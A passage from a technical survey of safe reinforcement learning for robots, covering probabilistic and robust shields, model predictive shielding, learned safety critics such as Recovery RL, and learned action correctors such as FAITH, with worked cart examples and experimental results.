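Their example amounts to a robot that enters room A or room B with equal probability. Each room has a safe route and a route that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash must not exceed 0.5. A policy that takes the crash route in only one room meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always crashes. When the robot proposes the crash route in room A, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room B. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with a safe policy. If it allows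 the crash route in both rooms by the same reasoning, the probability of a crash can reach 1.

Heck and colleagues therefore give the policy less freedom so that it stays within the limit. Their online shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the policy proposed if even the most dangerous policy it would then permit stays within the limit. In the example, if the policy first proposes the crash route in room A, the shield will allow it there in later episodes but never in room B. The shield must not add choices during an episode, because it would then allow the crash route in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always crash.

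Heck and colleagues tested several shields in grid worlds and on a power management problem. The table gives results for policies that pursued reward without regard to safety, with a limit of 20 percent. Each entry shows the probability of a violation, followed in parentheses by the share of actions that the shield allowed.

| Model | No shield | Only the safest actions | Threshold on each action | Online shield |
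|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 47.9% | 0% (77%) | 47.9% (about 100%) | 6.2% (87%) |
| Drone delivery, small grid | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (about 100%) | 16.0% (54%) |
| Drone delivery, large grid | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 19.7% (73%) |

The threshold on each action gave no protection in two of the three models. In the third, it allowed more actions than the online shield and stayed within the limit, though nothing guaranteed in advance that it would. The online shield took up to about 1.4 ms per decision and 430 MB of memory. That time fits within a robot's 20 ms control step, but the largest of these models had only about 87,000 states.

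A simpler way to limit the total risk is to add up the risks of the individual steps, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) does for a learned model. The chance of a violation during the run is at most this sum. For a limit of 5 percent over 1,000 steps, the average risk per step can be no more than 0.005 percent.

### When the probabilities are uncertain

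All of these calculations use the exact probability of each outcome, which designers rarely have. They can estimate it from samples, but a shield that treats the estimates as exact may allow actions that are too risky. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use a range for each probability and plan for the worst values in it.

The shield keeps a violation budget, the probability of a violation that the policy may still use up. Before each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield allows this choice if the expected next budget, under the worst-case transition probabilities in the allowed ranges, is no larger than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least as large as the unavoidable risk of a violation from that state.

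In the example with two rooms, the policy can assign a budget of 1 to room A and 0 to room B before the robot enters either. If the robot enters each room with a probability of exactly 0.5, the expected budget is 0.5, which meets the limit. This advance assignment gives the shield the information that was missing in the proof by Heck and colleagues. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore prove, under some conditions on the model, that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones.

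If the probabilities come from 100 samples, and the robot entered room A in 50 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for room A runs from about 0.4 to 0.6. The worst-case expected budget is then 0.6, so the shield rejects the assignment. It would accept a budget of 0.8 for room A, since 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the policy could then take the crash route there with probability 0.8. With 5,000 entries in 10,000 samples, the interval narrows to 0.49 to 0.51, and the budget for room A can rise to 0.98.

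The guarantee holds if every true probability lies within its interval. The method divides the permitted chance of error among all the transitions in the model, so each interval is wider than in this example. Samples cannot rule out an outcome that has not happened yet, so the designer must either list the possible outcomes of each action or assume a minimum probability for any outcome that can occur.

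Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on a media streaming problem, a grid world and Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often failed to meet the required safety probability when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shields always met it but led to lower rewards, and with very few samples no valid shield existed. With more data, the rewards came close to those obtained with a shield that used the true probabilities. Each measured safety probability rests on only 15 test episodes per evaluation and three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments. The samples came from a simulator that could try every action in every state. Collecting such data on a physical robot would require trying the dangerous actions.

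### Model predictive shielding

A continuous robot can avoid the table by checking only the situation it is in. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, describes a shield that does this with a simulator and a backup policy:

1. Simulate the nominal action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, simulate the backup policy for a limited number of steps.
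3. If the simulated robot violates the limits, or does not reach an invariant set in time, execute the backup policy's action instead.
4. Otherwise execute the nominal action.

The invariant set contains states in which the backup policy can keep the robot safe forever, such as standing upright or hovering. The proof of safety is by induction, as it is for projection. If the robot can recover now, it can still recover after the next step, because the shield accepts an action only when a simulation has found a recovery path from the resulting state, and otherwise the robot takes the first step along the recovery path it already has. The check can stop early if it runs out of time, since the shield may always treat an action as unsafe.

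The continuous cart from the earlier sections can use full braking as its backup policy. Suppose the policy proposes a = 1 at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9. In simulation, the cart reaches p = 0.595 and v = 1, and braking from there would stop it at p = 1.095, past the limit of 1. The shield therefore executes a = −1, whereas projection would execute a = 0.0525.

The difference is smaller over the whole approach to the limit. If the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of 1, the shield brakes for five steps until the velocity is 0.4, lets one acceleration through, and then brakes the cart to a stop at position 0.995 after 1.1 seconds. With projection, the first action uses up the entire margin, so the cart has to brake fully from then on and stops at position 1 after about 1 second.

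The stronger correction can also help if the model is wrong. If wear has reduced braking to 0.9, the cart can still stop at 0.95 after the shield's first intervention, but it would stop at about 1.05 after projection's 0.0525. The shield does not guarantee this margin, because it would have accepted 0.0525 if the policy had proposed it. Still, the example fits an argument by Fisac and colleagues, cited by Krasowski and colleagues, that moving away from danger works better than projection in uncertain real environments.

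The shield restricts the robot more when the backup policy is weaker. Full braking is the best way to stop the cart, so the check accepts every safe action. A weaker backup policy would fail to recover in some simulations where a better one could, and the shield would then reject some safe actions. The shield would still keep the robot safe, so a designer can train the recovery part of the backup policy by reinforcement learning. Bastani gives the example of a running robot with a learned policy for coming to a halt. The shield returns control to the task policy as soon as the check passes, so the robot may only slow down briefly.

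According to Pranger and Könighofer, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the fixed backup policy with a planner that considers task progress as well as safety.

Some robots cannot stay safe just by stopping. A cart that balances a pole can rest safely with the pole upright, but the slightest disturbance makes the pole fall. Bastani therefore adds a feedback controller and calculates a region around the upright position where the controller provably keeps the pole up. The calculation requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems, Bastani approximates the dynamics with polynomials, and the formal guarantee no longer applies. The method also assumes deterministic dynamics and accurate sensing. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends it to robots with random disturbances.

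### Checking one action or optimizing over all of them

Bastani's check simulates at most N steps, so its computation time grows in proportion to N. The time a structured solver takes for a predictive safety filter also grows in proportion to the length of its plan, but the solver has to solve a system of equations covering the whole plan several times, while the shield simulates a single plan once. The shield also needs no linear approximation of the dynamics and no convex set. For example, it would accept steering far enough to either side of the pillar.

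Masking checks every action, so the computation it requires grows with the number of actions. If each of an arm's seven joints has three possible commands, masking must check 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations at each step. Replacing an action takes only one check and one call to the backup policy. Krasowski and colleagues describe an intermediate method by Shao and colleagues, which checks several random actions near the rejected one, executes the closest that passes, and uses the backup policy only if none does.

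### How replacement, projection and masking compare

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches in the 2023 version of their study. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, under random disturbances with a known bound. Every safeguard used the same invariant set, so only the treatment of unsafe actions differed. They trained five versions of standard algorithms, with ten runs each, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the quadrotor.

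No safeguarded version violated safety on either task, during or after training. Without a safeguard, violations continued during training even after the policies converged. In the final quadrotor tests, the violation rates without a safeguard were 94 percent for PPO with continuous actions and 95 percent for TD3, but zero for PPO with discrete actions.

The table gives average rewards on the quadrotor for training without an extra penalty. Values closer to zero are better. The figures in parentheses are the share of steps in which the safeguard changed the action. Masking has no comparable figure because the study measured its intervention rate by the size of the safe action set.

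| Safeguard | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |
| Replacement with a random safe action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Replacement with the backup policy's action | −0.27 (27%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.26 (5%) |
| Projection | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

A different safeguard did best in each column. On average across all five algorithms, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones produced higher rewards than projection or masking, and required far fewer interventions than projection. The pendulum task was too easy to show clear differences between the methods.

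Krasowski and colleagues suggest that projection did worse because it places the executed action on the edge of the safe set, which often leaves a much smaller safe set for the next step. The cart is an extreme case. After projection chooses 0.0525, full braking is the only safe action left, while after the shield chooses −1, the next safe set runs from −1 to about 0.17. A random safe action also gives the algorithm experience from the whole safe set, not just its edge. Small numerical errors also sometimes left the projection without a solution, so it needed a fallback anyway.

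A constant penalty for each intervention gave the best results overall for both replacement and projection. With PPO and continuous actions, the penalty raised the reward of random replacement from −0.39 to −0.28 and reduced interventions from 23 to 10 percent of steps. PPO assumes that its data come from the current policy, and it did worse when the executed action was stored as though the policy had chosen it. With discrete actions and random replacement, storing actions this way lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised interventions from 2 to 82 percent.

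Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement over projection unless a barrier function or predictive controller is already available. Their evidence comes from two small balancing tasks where the best actions usually lie well inside the safe set, which favors safeguards that push the robot inward. Projection would probably do better on a task whose best actions lie on the edge of that set.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. The benchmark's continuous mask worked only with box-shaped action sets that shared a center, but the newer masks along rays remove this restriction. Markgraf and colleagues' 2025 analysis of action aliasing helps explain why projection benefited from a penalty, and Walter and colleagues measured the computing time, which had been discussed only in theory in the benchmark. The 2026 shields of Heck and colleagues and of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer probabilistic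 guarantees where no hard guarantee is possible, but they require a finite model of everything that affects safety. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* gives a probabilistic guarantee for continuous systems.

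## Learned critics that judge whether an action is safe

The shields described so far all need a model or simulator of the robot. A safety critic, usually a neural network, instead learns from experience to judge whether an action is safe. Checking an action takes a single pass through the network, however far ahead the danger lies. Most safety critics estimate either the probability of a future violation or the worst harm still to come.

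### The probability of a future violation

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, label each state with c = 1 if it violates a constraint and c = 0 if not. An episode ends at the first violation. Their critic learns the solution of

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ × average of Q(s′, a′).

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the robot's current policy takes there, and γ is a discount factor for risk, separate from the one for reward. If the state already violates the constraint, Q is 1 and the second term disappears because the episode is over. Otherwise Q is γ times the average Q at the next step. This critic is trained the same way as one that estimates the return.

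With γ = 1, Q is the probability that the robot will ever violate the constraint. With a smaller γ, a violation that is sure to happen k steps ahead counts for only γᵏ, so the critic accepts actions that lead to a violation far enough away. For example, when the cart is at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, an acceleration of 1 makes it impossible to stop in time. Even if the cart brakes fully afterwards, it crosses the limit at the seventh control step. With γ = 0.8, the value is 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, so a safeguard that rejects actions with values above 0.3 allows this one. If the policy proposes the same acceleration at the next step, the violation is five steps away and the value is 0.33, so the safeguard intervenes one step too late.

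Thananjeyan and colleagues used these two settings in one of their navigation tasks. A larger γ gives earlier warnings, but they found that when γ was too large, high values covered so much of the state space that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart.

### The worst harm still to come

The second kind of critic uses a harm function ℓ(s), which is negative or zero in permitted states and positive during a violation. For the cart, ℓ = p − 1. The critic estimates the highest value that ℓ will reach if the robot takes action a now and the best possible actions afterwards:

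Q(s, a) = max{ℓ(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

The first term is the present harm, and the second is the worst later harm under the best later control. The equation takes the larger of the two instead of adding them, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for one collision. For the cart, Q is the position where full braking would stop it, minus 1. In the usual state, Q is 0.095 for a = 1, −0.005 for a = 0 and −0.095 for a = −1. An action is safe exactly when Q is at most zero. The critic can also learn from near misses, because ℓ rises as the cart approaches the limit, whereas the label c stays at 0 until the cart crosses it.

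Control theorists call the study of this function Hamilton–Jacobi reachability and traditionally compute it on a grid. A learning algorithm can't use the equation as it stands, because it has false solutions. If a network outputs the same number everywhere, and that number is higher than any possible harm, both sides of the equation agree and training never corrects it. Fisac and colleagues removed this problem in 2019 with a discounted version:

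Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ max{ℓ(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}.

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends now and only the present harm counts. Each update shrinks the distance between any two estimates to at most γ times its previous value, so there is only one solution. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) had already obtained the same property with a different discounted formulation.

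Discounting also moves the learned boundary, because the value becomes a weighted average of the harms up to the worst moment, and the safe states before that moment lower it. For the cart's acceleration of 1, whose true value is 0.095, the equation gives −0.106 with γ = 0.9, −0.017 with γ = 0.95 and 0.070 with γ = 0.99. Critics using the first two values of γ would accept this unsafe action even after perfect training. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the value describes the true safe set only as γ approaches 1. Algorithms therefore usually start with a low γ, which makes learning stable, and raise it during training.

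In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) avoid shifting the boundary by multiplying each future value by a positive factor that shrinks with time. The factor never changes a value's sign, so the boundary stays in place at any discount rate, and they prove that the solution is still unique. Their theory covers reaching a target. For avoiding harm over an unlimited time, the same factor would shrink the value of every safe state to zero, and the critic would no longer show how large the margin is.

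Learning is also slow when each update uses only one recorded step, because information about a fall spreads back to earlier states one step at a time and accumulates the network's errors along the way. Chen and colleagues instead take the worst harm over a random number of recorded steps and use the network's estimate only for what follows. On simulated and real humanoids, this located the safety boundary and estimated the safety margin better than one-step updates did. Their critic evaluates a fixed policy, so it predicts whether the robot will fall under that policy, not whether a better policy could keep it upright.

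### From a verdict to an action

A critic can reject the cart's acceleration of 1, but the safeguard still has to find something else to execute.

The simplest method is to switch to a backup policy whenever the critic's value exceeds a threshold. This takes one evaluation of the critic and one of the backup policy, but it can work badly when the two policies choose opposing actions. Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023), in *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simulated robot whose target lies behind an obstacle. The task policy drives toward the obstacle, the recovery (backup) policy drives away from it, and the robot moves back and forth at the edge of the danger zone, sometimes even after training has converged. To reduce this conflict, they give the task policy an extra reward for proposing actions similar to the recovery policy's when the risk is high. When they tested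 the task policies with the recovery policy switched off, those trained with the extra reward had an average violation cost of 4.3 to 5.8, compared with 8.0 without it, and a task reward of 22.2 to 22.6, compared with 23.7.

A second method samples candidate actions and checks each one with the critic. SQRL, an earlier algorithm that Thananjeyan and colleagues used for comparison, samples from the policy until the critic accepts an action. A safeguard can also check a batch of candidates and take the accepted action nearest to the proposed one, which approximates projection without a formula for the safe set. Like the sampling methods discussed earlier, this method works badly when few actions are safe.

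The third method follows the critic's slope with respect to the action, which a neural network can provide with little extra computation. Suppose each step goes as far as would bring Q to zero if the slope stayed constant. With an exact critic, the cart's proposal of 1 moves to 0.095 and then to 0.0526, just above the true limit of 0.0525. The search approaches the safe set from outside, so it needs a small margin or a backup policy in case it stops too early. It can also get stuck where the slope is zero. This may happen to the robot in front of the pillar if driving straight ahead is the most dangerous action, because the slope is zero at that peak.

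Even with a critic, sampling and gradient steps still involve an online search, although each trial only requires evaluating a network. Some designers train another network to output the result of the search directly.

### Recovery RL

Recovery RL is a clear example of threshold switching on a robot that is still learning, though earlier algorithms also had safety critics. It has three learned parts: a task policy trained only to maximize reward, a critic that estimates the discounted probability of a violation, and a recovery policy trained to lower this estimate.

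1. Before the task begins, the designers collect offline data that deliberately includes violations. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot in various positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle.
2. The critic and the recovery policy train on these data.
3. During task training, the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's value for the nominal action exceeds the threshold.
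4. All three parts continue to learn. The task policy learns from its nominal actions, even when the robot executed something else, and the critic learns from the executed ones.

For the task policy, step 4 uses the environment design described in the discussion of projection. When Thananjeyan and colleagues trained this policy on executed actions instead, it rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free kind is a network trained to output low-risk actions, while the model-based kind learns to predict the robot's motion and plans a low-risk sequence of actions. The six simulated tasks included mazes, one of them seen only through camera images, and lifting a block out of a group without toppling the others. For each task, they added 1 to the numbers of successes and violations, then divided successes by violations. They compared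 Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety, and report that its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method, over ten runs per task. In the block-lifting tasks, only the model-based policy achieved this, and they suspect that planning made up for some of the critic's errors.

On a physical da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate arms, the policy had to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Its only input was small camera images. The model-free version was 3 times as efficient as the next best method, over three runs. It was also safer and more successful in a second task, which had an invisible forbidden zone.

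The ratio is useful for ranking methods, but it can look good even when the number of collisions is unacceptable. It also leaves out violations in the offline data. For the obstacle task, that data included 6,000 steps recorded on the physical robot, 649 of which contained a violation. The violations happened under supervision, so they were presumably gentler than a random crash, but a robot that must never touch anything cannot collect such data. In the block-lifting task, 1,000 steps of offline data worked almost as well as 20,000, though performance fell sharply with fewer than 1,000.

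Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded whether the recovery policy was acting when a violation occurred.

| Task | Offline steps with a violation | Violations during recovery, model-free | Violations during recovery, model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,163 of 10,000 | 83% | 86% |
| Block lifting | 363 of 20,000 | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm nearby | 896 of 20,000 | 55% | 27% |
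| Maze from images | 3,466 of 20,000 | 72% | 58% |
| Physical robot from images | 649 of 6,000 | 0% | not tested |

In the first two tasks, the critic usually detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't avert it. Some of these warnings may have come too late. With the published discount factors and thresholds, even a violation that is certain to happen triggers recovery only when it is at most two to eight steps away, depending on the task (two for the maze). On the physical robot, every violation happened while the critic rated the action as safe enough. So the critic, not the recovery policy, limited the hardware experiment, which is the most relevant one here.

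### Two robots and a touchdown line

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a learned safeguard under much harder conditions. Two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 meter field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, so its opponent can win by luring it into a mistake.

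The safeguard is trained before the task policy, which then trains with the safeguard in place. In a simulator, a critic and a fallback policy train against an adversary whose only objective is to make the robot fail. The critic takes 62 measurements and 12 joint commands as input, far too many for a grid. In operation, the safeguard passes on any action the critic accepts. Otherwise, it takes a fixed number of gradient steps to look for a nearby action that the critic accepts, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The critic serves as a discrete-time control barrier function. This idea comes from *Safety with Agency*, which builds on a proof that the exact safety value is a valid barrier function of this kind.

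In simulated games against eight alternatives, this policy won 76.5 percent of the time and had a safety rate of 90.0 percent. Four of the alternatives were single policies trained for both aims, and the other four were the same policies with the safeguard added only after training.

| Training method | Wins, no safeguard | Wins, safeguard added later | Safety rate, no safeguard | Safety rate, safeguard added later |
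|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0% | 51.3% | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| Reward penalty | 52.8% | 53.5% | 75.9% | 89.2% |
| Cost limit, constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 40.5% | 65.3% | 84.3% |
| Cost limit, adaptive penalty | 37.2% | 44.6% | 69.1% | 91.5% |

Adding the safeguard after training made every policy safer but hardly more successful, because the policies kept proposing actions that the safeguard had to correct. In a version of the game with a fixed attacker and defender, adding it lowered the first method's win rate from 68.1 to 46.0 percent. These results support the earlier argument for training with the safeguard present.

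Wu and colleagues then had a human play against the real robot, with the safeguard and the policy running on board at 50 Hz. In ten trials as attacker, the robot scored seven times and violated safety twice, while the best alternative scored five times and violated safety four times. In ten more as defender, it held the line seven times with one violation, compared with six times and two violations for the best alternative. Ten trials per role are too few to compare the methods reliably, but the much larger simulated tournament also favored Wu and colleagues' method.

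Wu and colleagues also prove that, under perfect safeguards, a safe opponent cannot exploit policies that are in equilibrium. The learned safeguard was not perfect, since about one simulated game in ten still included a violation. That is a good result for a game between small robots, but it would not be acceptable for a large robot working next to people.

### A learned constraint for projection

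A critic can also supply the constraint for a projection. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Deep QP Safety Filter*, learn the worst future value and, with a second network, how fast each action changes it. Write h for the worst harm still to come with its sign reversed, so that h is positive in recoverable states. If the dynamics are control-affine, the rate of change of h is linear in the action, and the safeguard solves

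minimize ‖a − n‖² subject to g(s)·a + d(s) ≥ −κh(s) and the motor limits.

The networks output g, d and h, and the designer chooses κ. This is the same barrier condition as before, except that the barrier is learned rather than found by hand. It also fixes the main weakness of the safety layer by Dalal and colleagues, which predicted only one step ahead, because h covers the whole future. The terms g and d describe h's rate of change.

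Each step in the training data records the state, the action and a measured safety signal. Kim and Kim lower the discount rate gradually, so that the per-step discount factor γ rises from about 0.905 to 0.9999. They first tested the method on the cart's system with a position limit on each side, where the exact answer is known. The learned value consistently approached the exact answer for control intervals from 0.1 to 0.005 seconds.

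While the networks are still inaccurate, their outputs can be inconsistent with each other, and then no action meets the constraint. In that case the safeguard falls back on the action that the critic estimates will raise h fastest. After training, the safeguard never needed this fallback in a million calls on the cart's system and two pendulums. It needed it in 0.23 percent of calls on the one-legged Hopper, whose foot contacts break the smoothness assumption.

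Kim and Kim then used the safeguard with PPO on two unstable systems, Hopper and a double pendulum rewarded for moving fast or far from the center, which makes failure more likely. With the safeguard, PPO learned faster, reached higher rewards and failed much less often than with the alternatives. One alternative used the same critic but switched to the safest action when the critic's value fell below a threshold. Kim and Kim tested only one threshold, so a better-tuned switch might do as well. Rao and colleagues plausibly suggest that a switch does worse because it acts only near the boundary and causes jerky corrections when the task policy keeps pushing outward. All of these experiments were in simulation, and the safeguard learned partly from failures, since a training episode ended whenever the system broke the constraint.

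### Where the critic is wrong

A safety critic trained on labels of 0 or 1 learns nothing about danger until a violation occurs. A harm function lets it learn from near misses too, but a robot that has only driven slowly still provides no data about braking from high speed. With offline data, the violations occur in a supervised phase, and with simulation they do not involve the real robot at all, as in the touchdown game. But a critic trained in simulation learns the simulator's physics, so if the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, it will misjudge the same states every time.

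Errors on unfamiliar actions are especially harmful because the rest of the system tends to find them. If the critic wrongly accepts 1 percent of dangerous actions and a search tries 100 dangerous candidates, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one gets through, assuming the errors are independent. Gradient steps can find such errors more directly, since they change the action until the critic accepts it, whether or not the action has become safer. If a wrongly accepted shortcut earns more reward, training also makes the task policy propose it more often, so the error rate on random test actions understates the risk. In Recovery RL, the critic keeps learning and will eventually correct such a mistake, but it learns to do so from the violations the mistake causes.

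Thananjeyan and colleagues make the risk estimate pessimistic by training two critics and using the higher of their estimates. If the critics erred independently and each missed 10 percent of the dangerous actions, both would miss only 1 percent. But if each also rejected 10 percent of the safe actions, the pair would reject 19 percent, leaving the robot less freedom to do its task. In practice the benefit is smaller, because two networks trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Larger ensembles have the same limitation. The model-based version of Recovery RL, for example, uses five networks to predict the robot's motion, but their disagreement can't reveal uncertainty where they all make the same prediction.

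A critic can also be pessimistic because of the policy it evaluates. Wang and colleagues train their critic on a robot that acts at random, so it predicts what would happen if the robot kept acting at random after the current action. In their navigation task, this critic led to more reward and fewer violations than one based on the recovery policy's own behavior. It would be far too strict for the cart, because random accelerations rarely amount to sustained braking, and the critic would flag many states from which the cart can easily stop.

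An even simpler approach is to add a margin. If the critic's prediction of the cart's stopping point may be off by up to 0.05, the safeguard can require a predicted stopping point of at most 0.95. In the usual state, this lowers the highest permitted acceleration from 0.0525 to −0.49, so the cart has to brake at half strength, and it can never reach a target at 0.97. The margin helps only if it is larger than the critic's worst error, and test data cannot establish that for states and actions they do not contain.

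Deliberately searching for a critic's errors takes more work but relies less on chance to find them. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) looks for counterexamples, states where the trained critic breaks the conditions for a valid safeguard, and trains the critic further on them until the search finds no more. A separate step then verifies the finished critic.

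## Learned networks that correct the action directly

Learned correctors replace the safeguard's online search with a single forward pass through a network. Researchers call this amortized projection because the optimization happens during training rather than at each control step.

The obvious way to train such a network is to have it copy a solver's answers for many states and proposed actions. But when a proposed action is unsafe, the nearest safe action lies on the boundary of the safe set, so small errors by the network will put the corrected action outside the set about as often as inside. Another method trains the network without a solver, using a loss function that penalizes the size of the correction and, usually much more heavily, any remaining danger.

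### How FAITH trains its corrector

FAITH, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, works this way. Its network outputs an adjustment, adds it to the nominal action n and clips the sum to the motor limits. Training minimizes the average of

‖a − n‖² + λ × max{0, Q(s, a) + δ}.

Here a is the executed action, and Q is a safety critic that predicts the worst future harm. The weight λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes predicted harm, and the margin δ ≥ 0 requires the prediction to stay at or below −δ instead of just below zero. If the proposal already meets this condition, the loss is lowest when the network changes nothing.

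The loss works like the earlier soft constraint, except that it does not halve the squared distance, so the weight λ has to be twice as large. For the cart at p = 0.5 and v = 0.9, with an exact critic and no margin, λ has to exceed about 20 to give the same answer as projection. Below that, the action with the lowest loss is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues start with a network that leaves actions almost unchanged and raise λ during training, so safety gradually takes priority.

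The training data have to cover situations that a good policy avoids. As the task policy becomes safer, it reaches fewer dangerous states, and a network trained only on recent data may forget how to handle them. FAITH therefore keeps a large store of old experience, including violations and near misses. It pairs the stored states with recorded and random nominal actions, so the corrector learns to handle actions that the current policy would not propose. In some training runs, the robot sometimes follows a backup policy, which gives the critic data on the low-harm actions it has to evaluate.

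The same loss also applies in states where no action is safe. The penalty is then active for every action, and the network balances the size of the correction against the predicted harm. Let a* be the least harmful action according to the critic. The action that minimizes the loss cannot have a higher loss than a*, so its predicted harm exceeds that of a* by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between any two permitted actions. For the cart, D = 2, so with λ = 1,000 the difference is at most 0.004.

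The cart often does better than this bound. In the unrecoverable state from the soft-constraint example, any λ above about 42 gives full braking without a separate emergency mode. The calculation assumes that the network finds the minimum for every input, but a trained network only approximates it.

### FAITH on the cart-like task and Car-Circle

Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy with the corrector in place, using the environment design and no safety term in the reward. They tested the method with three random seeds on their cart-like system and on Car-Circle, a driving task from the Safety Gym benchmark. For each seed, they chose the safest of three late checkpoints and evaluated it on new episodes.

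On the cart-like system, FAITH never violated the limit from a recoverable start. Its return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the optimal controller that Zhang and colleagues derived by hand. From unrecoverable starts, its average peak harm matched the optimal controller's to four decimal places. On Car-Circle, its safety rate was 100 percent, while every alternative violated the constraint at least occasionally.

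They then removed or changed parts of the method.

| Version | Safety rate, cart-like task | Safety rate, Car-Circle | Return, Car-Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 100% | 100% | 19.2 |
| A quarter of the maximum weight | 0.01% | 95.31% | 19.0 |
| Half the maximum weight | 99.99% | 99.48% | 18.5 |
| Twice the maximum weight | 100% | 100% | 17.9 |
| No stored runs of the backup policy | 83.87% | 97.66% | 18.2 |
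| Task policy trained without the corrector | 97.52% | 98.44% | 9.0 |
| Search over 1,025 sampled actions | 100% | 96.88% | 18.8 |

Safety drops sharply on the cart-like task when the weight is too small, although the return rises to −208. The arithmetic above suggests that below a certain weight, the action with the lowest loss is itself unsafe. Because the highest reward lies outside the limit, the task policy then learns to push as far as the corrector allows. Halving the weight has almost no effect on safety, but halving it again removes nearly all of it. Designers have no formula for predicting the weight at which this drop will occur on a new robot.

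Leaving out the backup policy's runs makes training unreliable, with a standard deviation across seeds of 27.92 percentage points. Two seeds near 100 percent and one near 52 percent would give that spread. Training the task policy without the corrector halves its return on Car-Circle, which agrees with the earlier evidence for training with the safeguard present. The corrector can also be reused. When Zhang and colleagues froze it and trained a new task policy through it, safety rates were 99.98 and 100 percent.

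The search in the last row uses the same critic and task policy as FAITH. It keeps any proposal the critic accepts, and otherwise picks the nearest acceptable action among 1,025 samples, or the least harmful one if none is acceptable. It was 18 times slower than the network on both tasks and, surprisingly, less safe on Car-Circle even though it evaluates far more actions. The search may have found actions that the critic wrongly accepts, the risk described earlier, whereas the network has to learn one smooth rule for many states and cannot exploit each local error. Three seeds are too few to confirm this explanation, but the result shows that more search with an imperfect critic does not always make a robot safer.

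### A humanoid that falls away from people

The larger test is the humanoid experiment mentioned at the start, with a simulated 29-joint Unitree G1. The protected regions represented people, so falling did not count as a violation. The comparison method adjusts the velocity command of a walking policy trained without safety terms. It uses a control barrier function for a simplified model that treats the robot as a point that can move at any commanded velocity. The table shows results over 4,096 runs per task, with two settings of the barrier.

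| Safeguard | Walking: safety rate | Walking: return | Pushed: safety rate | Pushed: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Barrier, most cautious setting | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Barrier, moderate setting | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

When the robot only had to walk, FAITH kept 97 percent of the return achieved without a safeguard. The moderate barrier kept nearly as much, but had 12 violations compared with FAITH's two. A simple barrier would therefore work almost as well on this task, if someone has found the right setting.

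In the second task, the robot received a push at the start of each run. FAITH's advantage over the most cautious barrier is less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Its return is much lower because the reward favors staying on course, while FAITH gives up balance when falling away from a protected region is the only way to avoid it. In runs where every method failed, the robot's deepest intrusion into the region with FAITH was on average about 40 percent smaller than without a safeguard and 7 to 13 percent smaller than with the barriers.

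Zhang and colleagues also ran the controller on a real G1 at 50 Hz, with boxes as the protected region. After a light push the robot recovered its balance, and after a strong one it fell away from the boxes onto its legs and torso. They present these runs as demonstrations and give no failure rates. Their measure of harm leaves out how hard the robot hits something, which would matter a great deal if it hit a person.

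### Editing an action by what it costs the task

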